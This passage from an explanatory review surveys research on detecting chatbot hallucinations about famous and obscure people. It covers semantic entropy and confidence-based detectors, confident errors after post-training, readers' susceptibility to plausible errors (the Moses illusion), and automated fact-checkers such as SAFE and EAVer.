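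These figures probably understate how much training helps with obscure people and may overstate how much it helps with popular ones. Suppose the model declined to answer 90% of the questions that would otherwise produce unassociated errors in the least popular group, and 50% in the most popular group. About 10 errors would then remain per 100 questions about obscure people, and about 27 per 100 about popular people. In that case, Bard's behaviour would be typical of models that learn to decline. Measuring refusal rates at each level of popularity would show whether Bard is typical.

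## Whether confidence scores and repeated answers reveal the error

When a chatbot answers a question that it should have declined, the answer may show signs of a guess. The model may have given its chosen words a low probability, or it may choose different words when somebody asks again. A detector can use either sign without an outside source. Anybody can repeat a question, even with the many commercial chatbots that hide their probabilities.

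### Ten answers to one question

One of the first detectors to rely on repetition was tested on biographies. For *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write about people, generated further versions of each text, and compared every sentence in the original with those versions. In one variant, a language model judges whether each new version supports the sentence, and the score is

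suspicion = versions that do not support the sentence ÷ all versions.

Suppose a biography puts Harry Shearer in *Jaws*. The sentence scores 0.8 and looks like an invention if two of ten new biographies repeat the claim, but it scores 0.2 and passes if eight do.

To test the scores, annotators labelled each sentence as accurate, as a minor inaccuracy (partly false but related to the subject) or as a major one (entirely made up and unrelated to the subject). The line about *Jaws* would probably be minor, and a murder trial that never took place would be major. These labels describe how far a sentence is from the truth, but they don't show whether the model confused two facts or had none.

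Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined the idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method groups answers by meaning, so that a change of wording doesn't count as a change of mind. Two answers share a group if each implies the other. "Chicago" and "the city of Chicago" do, but "Illinois" belongs elsewhere, because somebody born in Illinois may not come from Chicago. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

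semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over all groups. The unit is the nat. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

The table shows the entropy of ten answers to the question of where somebody was born.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten "Chicago" | 0 |
| Nine "Chicago", one "Honolulu" | 0.33 |
| Nine "Honolulu", one "Chicago" | 0.33 |
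| Five "Chicago", five "Honolulu" | 0.69 |
| Ten different towns | 2.30 |

When nine answers name one city and one names another, the sum is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.09 + 0.23, which is about 0.3 nats. The sum is the same whichever city is correct. A detector with a cut-off of 1 nat would therefore flag the ten towns but miss a model that gives the wrong city for Barack Obama nine times out of ten.

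Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, and did not claim that it would find errors that repeat. They use "confabulation" only for the varying errors, which is narrower than the usual sense.

### Errors that survive fifteen repetitions

How much a detector misses therefore depends on how often models repeat their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave trivia and science questions to open Qwen and Llama chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's most probable answer to each question, then drew 15 more with some randomness. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error only if all 15 had the same meaning as it did.

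As the models got larger, errors that varied across repeated answers became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

A model can make a self-consistent error without being certain of its answer. Tan and colleagues sampled at a *temperature* of 0.5, which squares the probabilities of the candidate words and rescales them to add up to one. If a model gives "Chicago" 90% and "Honolulu" 10%, this setting raises the chance of "Chicago" to about 99%, and the chance of 15 identical answers from about 21% to 83%.

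The detectors were tested on four models, including one from the Mistral family. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
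| Internal state, detector trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Internal state, detector trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the answers agreed, so their entropy is close to zero. Some correct answers vary a little and look more suspect, which is how a score can fall below 0.5. The other signals also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the definition doesn't guarantee that.

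Internal states still carried a useful signal, with scores higher than the 0.57 to 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues got from internal states on associated errors. The comparison is loose because the models, questions and detectors differed, but it is a reason not to treat "self-consistent" and "associated" errors as the same.

Using a second model can help more than checking the first one again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model process the question and answer, and trained a detector on that model's internal state. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, a detector using Qwen's own state scored 0.83, while one using the state of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87. Combining the two gave 0.88.

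This remedy depends on the two models making different errors. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, every configuration failed the same ten questions about scientists, and on questions like these a second model would probably confirm the wrong answer.

### Confidence before and after chat training

Some repeated errors may come from post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions. Of these, 12,509 came from Mallen and colleagues' PopQA and the rest from TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts.

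Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the T tokens of its answer:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T).

An answer counts as high-confidence if its average token probability reaches 0.95. This cut-off is less strict than it sounds because the first token of a name often determines the rest. A three-token name reaches 0.95 if the first token has a probability of 86% and the others are nearly certain.

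The counts below come from the study's main comparison of base and post-trained models. The last two columns are calculated from it.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
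| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident correct answers also increased, but far less, so high confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was right.

Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as real mistakes. Their instructions gave the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* as an example of a clear falsehood. John le Carré wrote that novel, but Fleming was also a British author of Cold War spy novels, so the claim is a profile-consistent error about Fleming.

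The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because the study's tables are inconsistent. In the main comparison, the 35-fold rise is for Qwen3-8B and the 10-fold rise is for Mistral-Nemo-12B. In a table that compares prompts, the 35-fold rise is for LLaMA-3-8B and the 10-fold rise is for Qwen3-8B. Post-training also makes Mistral-7B less accurate in the main comparison but more accurate in the breakdown by dataset. Every table still shows a large rise in confident errors, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

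Part of the rise comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave post-trained models a bare question without that format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in LLaMA-3-8B. The base versions made 63, 92 and 18 such errors. The researchers attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but by these counts the format accounts for about half of it in Mistral and most of it in the other two.

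In the same study, one Llama model made more confident errors after each stage of post-training. It made 63 as a base model and 258 after learning to imitate sample answers. The number rose to 621 after *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and to 852 after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

Huang and colleagues explain the preference stage mathematically. A common method minimises the loss −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the better answer than that of the worse one, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers even if the model has no information that favours either.

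Capping the gap reduced confident errors, but mainly when training was long. Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After one pass through the data, it made 1,630 with ordinary preference training and 1,591 with the cap. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with ordinary training and 1,559 with the cap. The chat model already made most of its confident errors before the experiment, so the experiment can't show what caused them.

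### Whether repetition still works on chat models

Huang and colleagues also drew ten new answers for each confident error, at a temperature of 0.7. They report that 68.4% of the errors came back, but their detailed results give that figure for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. The correct answer appeared in only 7.1% of Mistral's new answers and 5.9% of Qwen's. Asking again therefore rarely exposes such an error, and it gives the correct answer even less often.

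According to the same study, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones, which is close to guessing. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether these figures cover all answers or only the confident ones. This matters because a highly confident model will usually repeat its answer whether or not the answer is correct.

The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that the score of 0.51 applies to confident answers. Their models had also been through chat training, yet semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between repeated answers. Huang and colleagues separately tested only confident answers, and agreement between repeated answers scored similarly poorly, at 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. Even there, the spread of the model's final probabilities over all possible words scored 0.69 and 0.73, so a weak sign of uncertainty remained.

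Confident errors are also a minority. In the main comparison, 84% to 95% of the post-trained models' errors fell below the 0.95 cut-off. Rejecting every answer below the cut-off would remove those errors, but also 30% to 55% of the correct answers.

Telling models to admit doubt affected some much more than others. When Huang and colleagues asked models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident, Qwen3-8B dropped or corrected 75% of its confident errors but also lost about a third of its confident correct answers. The same instruction removed only 5% of a Llama chat model's confident errors and 8% of Mistral's.

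### Confident errors and popularity

Huang and colleagues found that the rate of confident errors on PopQA peaked for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month and was lower for the most popular subjects. This suggests that confident errors don't come mainly from mixing up stored facts, because they should then be most common for subjects about which a model has stored a lot.

This counts against linking confident errors to fame. A model that has little information about somebody can still give the same answer repeatedly. In the earlier example of the Danish architect Karen Holm, the best-informed model gave Copenhagen a probability of 50%. If post-training raised that to 96%, the model would nearly always answer "Copenhagen" without having any more information about her.

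But a peak in the number of errors per question doesn't show how likely each error is to be confident. Suppose a model makes 80 errors per 100 questions about obscure subjects, 8 of them confident, and 20 errors per 100 questions about famous subjects, 5 of them confident. Confident errors are more common for obscure subjects, but 25% of the errors about famous subjects are confident, compared with 10% of the errors about obscure ones. A confidence score would therefore miss a larger share of the errors about famous subjects. The published peak could occur whether errors are more often confident for famous subjects or for obscure ones.

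The band from 10 to 10,000 views is also very wide, covering both people whom almost nobody looks up and people with a substantial public record. Obama and an unknown Brenda Johnston probably both fall outside it.

When a model is confidently wrong, the correct answer appears to rank higher among the alternatives if the fact is better known. Huang and colleagues took about 500 confident errors from each of two models and checked where the correct answer's first token ranked among all possible tokens. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, it was in the top five for 46% of Mistral's errors and 56% of Qwen's, with median ranks of 6 and 5. On PopQA, it was in the top five for 21% and 28%, with median ranks of 42 and 16.

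So two wrong answers that look equally confident may arise in different ways. When the model got a well-known fact wrong, the correct answer was often a close competitor, as Honolulu would be for Obama's birthplace, but with lesser-known facts there was often no sign of it. Huang and colleagues conclude that confident errors don't come from near misses, which fits their PopQA results better than their TriviaQA ones. However, the two sets of questions differ in more than popularity, and the correct answer's first token may rank high by coincidence if many names begin the same way.

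### Errors that no rephrasing corrects

Repeating a question word for word is a limited test, since a different wording might produce the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rewording to sort errors by whether the model could ever answer correctly. They re-asked trivia and other factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and several levels of randomness.

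If any version produced the correct answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a *confabulation*. Yarin Gal co-authored both this study and the semantic entropy paper, but the latter uses "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, a wrong answer that changes between attempts. Here it is clearer to call the two kinds correctable and persistent errors.

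When Kim and colleagues asked the model only for an answer, 62% of the errors were correctable and 36% were persistent. When they also allowed it to say "I don't know", the persistent share dropped to 4%, because the model expressed doubt at least once about most of the errors that had been persistent. Many errors that seem persistent may therefore be guesses the model would withhold if allowed to.

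The division assumes that a correct answer shows accessible knowledge, but it may be a lucky guess. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing a person's birthplace on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, 30 paraphrases would produce at least one correct answer 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues showed that their paraphrases gave away almost nothing about the answer, but the models could still have guessed correctly. Correct answers were also fairly rare. For half of the correctable questions, at most about one paraphrase in six drew a correct answer from Gemma, or one in eight from Llama.

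They then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. Seven detectors relied on some measure of uncertainty. The table shows the average share of errors they missed.

| Type of error | Missed, answer-only instructions | Missed, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 34% | 50% |
| Correctable | 36% | 36% |
| Doubt expressed at least once | 23% | 31% |

The detectors worked from the original question in both columns. The columns differ in which errors counted as persistent. The 50% therefore applies to the few errors that the model kept asserting even when it was allowed to admit doubt.

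This evidence is weaker than it looks because the detectors varied widely. The standard deviation for that figure was 33.5 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two kinds of error. The miss rates also don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

Uncertainty signals read from the model's internal state were the best at catching persistent errors, and they caught these more often than correctable errors. Signals in the wording of the answer were the worst. Kim and colleagues suppose that persistent errors mostly come from missing knowledge. If so, this result agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that internal signals reveal a missing fact more readily than a confused one. But Kim and colleagues did not look at how popular the subjects were or trace where the answers came from.

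### Asking the model to check a sentence

A model can also be used to check its own output. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) started from 26,803 true sentences. A language model paraphrased each one, then changed one keyword to make it false but plausible. For example, it changed a sentence about the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey to say he was from Ireland. The same model then classified each sentence by whether it contained misinformation.

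GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step. With reasoning, it also flagged about 11% of the true sentences. GPT-4 Turbo did about the same, and Llama 3.1 70B caught 68.5% with reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning caught more than 80% of the errors about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment.

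Kadotani and colleagues divided the sentences into 20 groups and found that the share of errors caught tended to rise with Wikipedia page views (rank correlation 0.574). This fits the simple explanation that more knowledge leads to better answers and better checking. However, they added together the views for both things named in each sentence, so a sentence that names an obscure musician and Scotland counts as popular because many people read about Scotland.

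A planted error is also easier to catch than a model's own. A model that has learned that Mounsey is Scottish can reject "Ireland" by recalling the fact, but one that has wrongly connected him with Ireland would write "Ireland" itself and then probably approve it. When the researchers blanked out the changed words and had a model fill them in, it produced the planted error only 3.17% of the time, compared with the 0.775% expected by chance. Most of the test errors were therefore not ones the model would have made at that point.

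The rise with popularity is therefore little evidence about errors like the Obama one. It shows that a model with more information about a subject can correct somebody else's mistake about it, whereas Cheang and colleagues studied mistakes that the information itself seemed to cause.

### Repeated errors about the famous and the obscure

In all of this research, scattered answers are good evidence that a model is guessing, but researchers disagree about what a repeated wrong answer means. Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors, which became more common as subjects became more popular, were the harder kind to expose by asking again. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors, most of them repeated, were concentrated among less popular subjects.

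Both findings could be true of the models tested. Cheang and colleagues tested base models, which tend to give scattered answers when they lack information. Huang and colleagues found the same in their base models, but also found that post-training turned many uncertain errors into confident ones. A chatbot's repeated errors may therefore include both confused facts about well-known people and default guesses about little-known ones. If so, asking again would be less effective at revealing invented details about obscure people than the base-model results suggest.

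This remains untested because nobody has measured popularity, repetition, and the effect of hiding the subject's name on the same answers. Huang and colleagues had page views but did not hide the subject's name to see whether a wrong answer depended on it. Tan and colleagues defined repetition most strictly but did not sort their questions by popularity. Researchers could test it directly by asking a chat model about people at several levels of popularity, repeating each question, and checking which repeated errors change when they hide the name.

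Short questions also don't show how repetition would work on an entire biography. A model might give an obscure man a different school and job each time but always call him Norwegian because his name sounds Norwegian. SelfCheckGPT would flag the school and job but pass the nationality, which in this case is probably right.

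## Whether readers notice

Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has only the text and what they already know, without the model's probabilities or alternative versions of the answer. Psychologists have known since 1981 that readers often don't object to a false statement even when they know the truth.

### Moses and the ark

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", even though they knew the ark was Noah's. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates their experiments and those of the next two decades.

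In the first experiment, participants read questions one at a time on a screen, with five seconds for each. A separate check established whether they knew the correct name, so that not knowing it didn't count as missing the error. They answered the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time, though this figure rests on only four questions. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson asked people to judge statements instead, which is closer to reading a chatbot's answer. Participants missed about 27% of the errors. This experiment also used paper booklets instead of a screen, so the change of task may not explain the whole drop.

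The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one. Few people overlook the error if the question says that Nixon took the animals. In three Dutch studies in Büttner's table, participants missed 24% to 30% of the errors in statements when the wrong word was closely related to the right one, and 10% to 17% when it was less closely related. Similarity in sound matters less. Erickson and Mattson tried four substitutes that sounded like the right word, and three of them fooled almost nobody.

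One of the Dutch studies, by van Oostendorp and Kok, also had some participants memorise pairs linking the wrong names with other words from the sentences. This raised the share of missed errors from 30% to 44% for closely related names and from 17% to 32% for the others. A reader who has often seen Barack Obama's name next to Chicago may therefore be more likely to accept that he was born there. If so, the text that leads a model to make the error could also lead a reader to miss it.

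### Close enough to accept

When people answer a question that contains a wrong name, the main reason can't be that they noticed the error and politely answered the question they thought the speaker meant. Reder and Kusbit (1991) asked some participants to answer every question as if it were correctly worded and others to point out the distorted questions. Ignoring the errors was faster and easier than reporting them. In the first experiment, participants who were looking for distorted questions still missed 33% of them.

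Forgetting does not fully explain the misses, because participants who studied the relevant facts just beforehand answered faster but still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% without studying. They had not skipped the wrong word either. In an experiment that showed one word at a time, participants who missed an error had spent longer on the wrong word than on the sentence's other content words.

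Reder and Kusbit favoured a *partial-match* account, in which a reader compares a sentence with what they remember and accepts it if enough of it fits. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament leaders who received commands from God, so the sentence about the ark fits well enough. People rely on this shortcut because it is quick and usually works, since everyday speech is full of small slips that don't change the meaning.

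On this account, a knowledgeable reader will miss an error that fits what is known about a person. Obama's long connection with Chicago, for example, makes the city a plausible wrong answer about him, and it also makes the false sentence fit well with what the reader remembers.

Where an error appears in a sentence also affects whether readers notice it. Brédart and Modolo found that people missed 9% of wrong names in sentences such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", but 34% when the sentence emphasised something else. When Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs, participants found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. Biographies often mention a birthplace or university in passing, as in "the Chicago-born president signed the act in 2010", where a reader's attention is on the act.

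### Second thoughts

Knowing a fact well does little to help readers notice an error about it. Cantor and Marsh (2017) note in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* that readers often accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, even when the same readers later show they know it is the Pacific.

Having time to think helps readers notice errors only somewhat. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 Americans twenty multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Some concerned famous people. One asked what kind of tree Lincoln allegedly chopped down, when the legend is about Washington, and another named Sylvester Stallone instead of Arnold Schwarzenegger as the actor who protects Sarah Connor in a film. In the second of their three experiments, participants had four seconds to give a first answer while also remembering a pattern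 of dots. They then had unlimited time to give a final answer.

Participants recognised 13% of the distorted questions at first and 34% after thinking about them. They gave the right final answer to 91% of the undistorted questions, so few of the misses came from not knowing the facts.

People who missed an error still seemed to sense that something was wrong. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 72% when they got a distorted question wrong and 90% when they got an undistorted one right. This doubt was weakest on the questions that fooled the most people, so it helps readers least when an error is convincing.

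Readers who become more suspicious can also wrongly reject questions that contain no error. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues, another Dutch group in Büttner's table, told some participants to answer as accurately as they could and others to balance accuracy and speed. Those told to focus on accuracy missed 18% of the errors, compared with 33% for the others, but they also rejected more questions that had nothing wrong with them. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports a similar trade-off. People noticed more distortions when the font was hard to read, but they gave fewer correct answers to a sound question. Chatbots' answers are normally easy to read, which may make readers less critical, although the study tested a difficult font rather than difficult prose.

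### Small and large errors in a chatbot's answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested readers on answers written by a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had the chatbot write three answers to each. The first was a genuine answer, which the researchers checked. The second contained a *minor hallucination*, a subtle change to the genuine answer, and the third a *major hallucination*, a substantial change.

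One question was how Napoleon's height compared with that of other men of his time. The genuine answer was 1.69 metres, slightly below average. The minor hallucination was 1.63 metres, notably short, and the major one was 2.18 metres. Another question was what colour the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer was white. The minor hallucination was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, supposedly a secret of the world's space agencies.

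In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each rated 18 answers, six of each type, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer carried a warning that it might be wrong about people, places or facts. The percentages below combine both groups. Those for "rated accurate" and for genuine answers rated inaccurate are calculated from the published figures.

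| Type of answer | Rated accurate | Unsure | Rated inaccurate | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 72% | 19% | 8% | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 48% | 24% | 29% | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 25% | 22% | 53% | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Participants accepted nearly half of the minor hallucinations and a quarter of the major ones.

Nahar and colleagues measured the size of each effect with *partial eta squared*, which is

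variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation).

The effect size was 0.59 for the type of answer, which is very large, but only 0.02 for the warning. The warning raised the share of minor hallucinations that people rated inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and of major ones from 48% to 57%. It had no significant effect on ratings of genuine answers, so it did not make people distrust everything. But warned participants were about as willing as the others to like or share false answers.

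The ratings also allow a rough comparison with automatic detectors. If "inaccurate" is ranked as most suspect, followed by "unsure" and then "accurate", the percentages in the table give an AUROC of about 0.64 for minor hallucinations and 0.78 for major ones. Both are better than guessing, which would give 0.5. The figure for minor hallucinations is within the range that Cheang and colleagues' internal detectors reached on associated errors. However, the two tests used different texts and different kinds of error, and the combined ratings don't show how well each person told the answers apart.

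The difference in how believable readers found minor and major hallucinations is partly built into the experiment, because the researchers told ChatGPT to make the minor changes subtle and the major ones noticeable. The ratings show how much more noticeable the major changes were, but not how often readers miss the errors that chatbots make unprompted.

The study is also old for this field. Nahar and colleagues expected newer models to make little difference, but the evidence they gave is weak support for a prediction about today's models. It comes from an earlier study, which found that larger versions of GPT-2 wrote only slightly more credible fake news than smaller ones.

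### How users say they spot errors

After the experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers to be false. Given a list of reasons, 71% chose unverifiable claims, 58% chose logical errors and 58% chose a lack of common sense. A claim that the sun is neon green or that Napoleon was more than two metres tall conflicts with common sense, but a claim that someone was born in an ordinary place or attended an ordinary university does not.

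In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about errors they had met in everyday use of language models (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had noticed hallucinations, 18% had not and 14% were unsure. Among those who had noticed some, 58% said they recognized the errors by the poor content of an answer, for instance because it was inconsistent or plainly wrong. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

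In these replies, people could describe only the errors they had caught. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". A user who had accepted twenty believable mistakes and rejected one absurd one would report recognizing errors by their absurdity.

Of the participants, 38% said they always checked answers, 51% said sometimes and 11% said never. These figures may overstate how often people check, since some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted to relying on the model's summaries without question. The researchers also cite a worldwide survey in which 66% of employees used such output without checking it.

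One participant checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear, a rule under which nearly any dull invented biography would go unchecked. Another was more likely to check an answer when a mistake would have serious consequences, when the answer seemed illogical, or when they knew too little to judge it. That rule would prompt a check on a stranger's biography even if every line sounded reasonable, because the reader would realize they knew nothing about the person.

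Ryser and colleagues recommend that users use their intuition, especially when they can't check an answer, but warn that intuition can create false confidence. It is likely to help most when an answer contradicts itself or something the reader knows.

### Plausible answers about things that don't exist

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on invented subjects. Three academics assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The last round included questions about things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education.

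The chatbot LeChat wrote that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes based on other documents. None of the three assessors reported a problem with Gemini's answer, although they knew the purpose of the experiment. They may have read the list as useful background to a correct denial, so this is less striking than if they had accepted the charter itself.

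Over the three rounds, the assessors tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant or even real. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that errors become harder to recognise as the language becomes more fluent and plausible. Their study can't establish this, though it may well be true, because they did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same false answer, and all three assessors belonged to the research team.

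The finding about references matters for invented biographies because a list of publications or a link to an employer may seem to confirm the biography when the model has invented those too.

### Does knowing a celebrity help?

These studies vary how wrong a text is, how well an error fits, or how carefully people read. None varies both the kind of error and how famous the person is. Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics, and only a few of their questions were about named people, such as Napoleon and Bill Gates.

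Their major hallucinations are therefore a poor stand-in for wholesale invention. Readers could reject a giant Napoleon because they already had some idea of his height, but they would have no such idea about Brenda Johnston. The finding that readers notice large errors more often than small ones may not hold when the subject is someone they have never heard of.

Fame could affect noticing in two ways, which a simple formula separates. Let k be the chance that a reader knows the true fact, d the chance that a reader who knows it notices the error, and g the chance that a reader who doesn't know it doubts the statement anyway. Then

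chance of noticing = k × d + (1 − k) × g.

The Moses experiments mainly measure how often readers notice an error when they know the correct fact. They show that this rate can be far below 100%, especially when the error fits the context. A person's fame mainly makes readers more likely to know the correct fact, but only if that fact is widely known.

Suppose that 30% of readers know a celebrity's birthplace and half of them notice when it is given wrongly. Suppose also that 5% of the remaining readers doubt it. The chance of noticing the error is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 19%. Almost no readers know an obscure person's birthplace, so only about 5% would doubt a wrong one. But if readers are more cautious about obscure people and 25% doubt the birthplace, they will doubt it more often than the celebrity's. These figures are invented, and the studies above don't show which case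 is more realistic.

Doubt is also less useful when readers don't know the subject, because they doubt true statements too. Nahar's participants rated 8% of genuine answers inaccurate. A reader who doubted a quarter of all statements about unfamiliar people, whether true or false, could not tell which ones were wrong.

A reader might be more likely to become suspicious of an invented biography than of a celebrity's biography with one mistake, because the invented one contains more false details, even if the reader accepts nearly all of them. If a reader has a 5% chance of doubting each false detail, and these chances are independent, the chance of doubting at least one of ten is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because somebody who believes the first few sentences will probably believe the rest.

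### An experiment that would separate fame from error type

A direct test would use biographies of real people at several levels of popularity. Researchers would prepare four versions of each biography: one accurate, one with a single false detail that fits the rest, one with a single false detail that doesn't, and one almost entirely invented. The errors should come from chatbots' own answers where possible. Each participant would see only one version of each biography and mark every statement they doubted.

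The researchers would also have to find out what each participant already knew. Asking straight afterwards is risky because, as Beucler and colleagues note, reading a distorted question makes people less likely to recall the right answer later. Asking just beforehand would draw attention to the facts being tested. A quiz some weeks earlier, with many unrelated questions, would reduce both problems.

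Participants would then search for the details they had doubted, so the researchers could distinguish noticing an error from confirming it. Some should also have a reason to care, such as deciding whether to hire the person, because a quarter of the users in Ryser's survey said their checking depended on the consequences of a mistake.

The most informative comparison would be between how often readers miss a single plausible false detail about a celebrity and how often they miss one about a stranger. If the rates were about equal, knowing about a celebrity would offer little protection against the errors that chatbots typically make about celebrities. If readers marked more of the false details about strangers, the researchers would need to check how often they also marked true details in strangers' accurate biographies. If they marked those just as often, they were only being cautious.

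## Whether fact-checkers can settle the matter

A reader can look up a sentence they doubt, and software can look up every sentence. Either search helps only if it finds evidence that settles the question.

One false claim from a chatbot is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Another, made up for this example, is that Brenda Johnston taught chemistry at a school in Portland. The model has no information about Johnston.

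### Looking up two claims

Many current checkers follow the design of SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which dates from 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google search. It checks an answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for instance by changing "he" to "Barack Obama", and decides whether the claim is relevant.
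3. It writes a search query and collects the results, up to five times per claim.
4. It compares the claim with the results and gives a verdict.

Any good biography of Obama gives his birthplace as Honolulu, which contradicts the claim that he was born in Chicago. But many pages about him also mention Chicago, and a search for "Obama born Chicago" will favour pages that contain all three words, which a careless checker could take as support. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A search for the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so a checker can easily misread the year.

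They also measured how often checkers accept claims they should reject:

false support rate = unsupported claims accepted ÷ all unsupported claims.

The table gives this rate on two sets of long chatbot answers. People labelled the claims in the second set.

| Checker | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore's method | 57% | 47% |
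| VeriFastScore (2025) | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer (2026), Qwen3-8B version | 42% | 36% |

SAFE accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims, even though this test ran it on GPT-4.1, which is newer than the model it originally used. Small differences in the table mean little, because the checkers split answers into claims differently and the test counted only claims that closely matched the wording of a reference list. The labels also group contradicted claims with claims that lack evidence, so the rates don't show which kind a checker is more likely to accept.

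SAFE checks claims against short search snippets, which may leave out the sentence needed to judge the claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a later checker, FaStFact, that collects longer passages for this reason. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that summarises whole documents, then looks in each one for details the summary left out. This checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on claims from AI-written research reports.

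### Choosing what to check

Checking every claim can take many searches. SAFE can make 13 calls to a language model or search engine for a single claim. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it averaged about 107 searches per answer, while EAVer averaged about three. EAVer groups claims about the same subject and skips the search when its confidence is high for every claim in the group.

This works only if the checker is more confident about the claims it judges correctly. EAVer's verdicts were correct for 85% of claims when its confidence was high, 67% when it was medium and 80% when it was low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often seem familiar and lead to broad searches, while low-confidence claims often contain unusual names that lead to more precise searches.

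A claim about Brenda Johnston would therefore probably prompt a search. The claim about Obama might not, because Cheang and colleagues found that models were about as confident in associated errors as in correct answers. A checker that shares the chatbot's confused association could approve Chicago without looking it up.

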